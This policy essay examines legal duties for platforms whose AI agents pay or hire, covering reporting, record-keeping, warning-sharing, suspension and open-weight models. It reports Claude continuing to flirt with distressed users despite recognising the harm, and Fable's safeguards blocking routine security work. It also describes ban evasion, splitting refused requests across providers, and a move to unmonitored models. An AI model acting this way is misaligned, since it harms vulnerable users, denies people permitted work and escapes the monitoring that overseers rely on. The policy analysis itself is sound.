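Congress may replace the state laws. A House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on another bill in September. It would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. That duty could cover crimes by customers, depending on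 how Congress words it.

A closer precedent is the US law that requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. This duty works because the material itself is illegal. A platform that had to report suspicious errands would have to guess whether they were part of a crime.

The platform would also have a reason to report too many alerts. Egan and Heim describe how US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp increase in reports. Egan and Heim draw a lesson about enforcement from this, and they are right that an unenforced duty achieves little. But a bank that fears a fine for not reporting also has a strong reason to report when in doubt. A platform in that position might forward all 10,092 alerts from the example, leaving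 the police to find the 93 that mattered.

A secrecy rule like banking's ban on tipping off customers could also stop an agent from telling an unwitting user why it won't continue. If lawmakers want platforms to report ordinary crime, they should probably limit the duty to cases that a person has reviewed and let the agent explain its refusal.

### Keeping records

A useful record of an agent's activity would contain the user's instructions, what the agent read, and what it did, much like the payment records that banks have proposed for shopping agents.

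Anthropic now keeps requests to Fable, its most capable generally available model, for 30 days to detect misuse, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The law firm expects this to deter some privacy-conscious users. Banks, by comparison, keep records for at least five years. Thirty days may be enough to connect the pieces of a split task, but the record could be gone by the time a supplier's reminder, weeks later, alerts a business to a false invoice.

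The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but an agent that runs errands wouldn't normally count as high-risk. European data protection law, meanwhile, bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

A sensible compromise would be for platforms to delete ordinary conversation quickly but keep the record of each payment or hire for longer, with the instruction that led to it. Customers with zero data retention could store that record themselves, as businesses already do with their accounts. But a dishonest customer would delete it, so having customers store the record would help honest businesses prove what happened more than it would help catch criminals.

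### Sharing warnings

When Anthropic bans an operation, it often tells other AI companies what it found. It also receives such warnings, including a tip from OpenAI about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's service, which led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya disguised as grassroots opinion. No general law requires AI companies to exchange these warnings.

Sharing information is most useful against people who divide their work between providers. The virologists' platform sent the requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, so neither company had all the requests. Egan and Heim foresaw that customers could do the same with computing power, renting a little from each of several companies to stay below the threshold. They compare this to "structuring", or splitting cash deposits to avoid a bank's reporting limit.

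They also warn that US competition law may restrict what rival companies tell each other, and they want the government to publish guidance on this. This seems solvable, since a company can describe a fraudster without discussing prices.

Mistakes are more worrying, because a shared list of suspected AI users could lock an innocent person out of every major provider at once, much as Harry's trouble with one bank followed him to the next. Companies could reduce this danger by sharing the method used and technical traces, such as a fake shop's web address, and by naming people only after an investigation. Anyone on a list would also need a way to challenge their inclusion.

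### Suspending service

Companies already ban accounts freely under their own terms. Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. But the effect of a ban can be short-lived. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform and worked with partners to take down the networks the platform used. The operator was back within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through partner services that kept no data.

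This operator was unusually determined and had paying customers to keep. A casual fraudster might give up, and even a determined one loses time and money with every ban. Still, suspension is better at interrupting a crime than at keeping the criminal off the platform.

For that purpose, a platform could hold a single payment or courier booking while it asks the customer about it, rather than close the whole account. An honest business would then face an hour's delay instead of losing the agent that runs its payroll. Anthropic lets people appeal against a ban, which matters more as customers come to depend on agents, but the ban has already done harm by the time they appeal.

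A duty to act on specific warnings would be the easiest to defend. If a bank tells a platform that a particular account is forwarding stolen money, the platform has to review only that account, decide promptly, and record its reasons. This is easier than finding one crime among ten thousand sessions.

### How far the duties should go

Bank-style duties for all platforms would cover the most crimes, but they would also apply to the student who wants help with an essay, and banks' own experience weighs against reporting on that scale. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues for legal duties one level further up, on the companies that supply computing power, covering the use of AI as well as its development. Those companies are few and easy to regulate, but they know even less than the AI platform about what an agent is doing for its user.

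Duties limited to agents that pay or hire would avoid most of that burden. Payments and hires are also the points where an agent's task starts to affect a stranger. A law would have to define these agents by what they do, not how companies market them, because any agent with a browser can fill in a payment form. Such duties would not cover the Iranian surveillance software or most of the spies' work. A fraudster could also have an agent write a job advertisement and then post it by hand, but would then have to do the part of the work that leaves a trail.

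Relying on the model's own judgement costs less and protects privacy better. Before forwarding money, an agent could ask where it came from and who is receiving it. A practised liar will have an answer ready, but the lie would be recorded as evidence of intent. The questions might also alert honest users, as the survey did for Linda.

However, models' judgement has been both too lax and too strict. Claude kept flirting with distressed users after noting in its reasoning that this was harmful. Mishcon de Reya found that Fable's safeguards stopped legitimate security professionals from doing routine work. A platform that relies on its model's judgement should therefore at least have to test how often the model makes each kind of mistake.

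The simplest approach is to hold only users liable. The dishonest user is usually guilty under existing law, and everyone else's conversations stay private. But the police have to find that user first, and if the user stole an API key, the evidence points to the key's owner, who is another victim. This approach also gives the platform little reason to prevent the next crime.

The strongest case is for combining questions from the model with duties on the platform. When its agents make payments or hire people, the platform would have to keep records, check customers and respond to warnings. The arithmetic supports limiting the duties to these situations, which also avoids burdening most honest users. Support for a general duty to report suspicion is much weaker.

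### Models that no provider watches

Any of these duties could push criminals towards open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, where no one else can see their requests or close their accounts. Mishcon de Reya suggests that more sophisticated attackers may already use such models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

There is some evidence that users turn to other models when safeguards get in their way. Anthropic reports that staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable and switched to older or rival models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. A Chinese military researcher ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. These were well-resourced users, not ordinary fraudsters. Running a capable agent privately takes equipment and some skill, although a criminal could pay someone else to do it.

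The objection is strong against duties that depend on catching every user, but fairly weak against narrower ones. A private agent still has to pay through a bank or cryptocurrency exchange, post its job on a marketplace or book its driver through an app. Those companies can watch their own part of the scheme whichever model the agent uses. Stricter rules for hosted agents would therefore shift more of the detection work to these companies, which would need to recognise an odd errand without help from the agent's provider.
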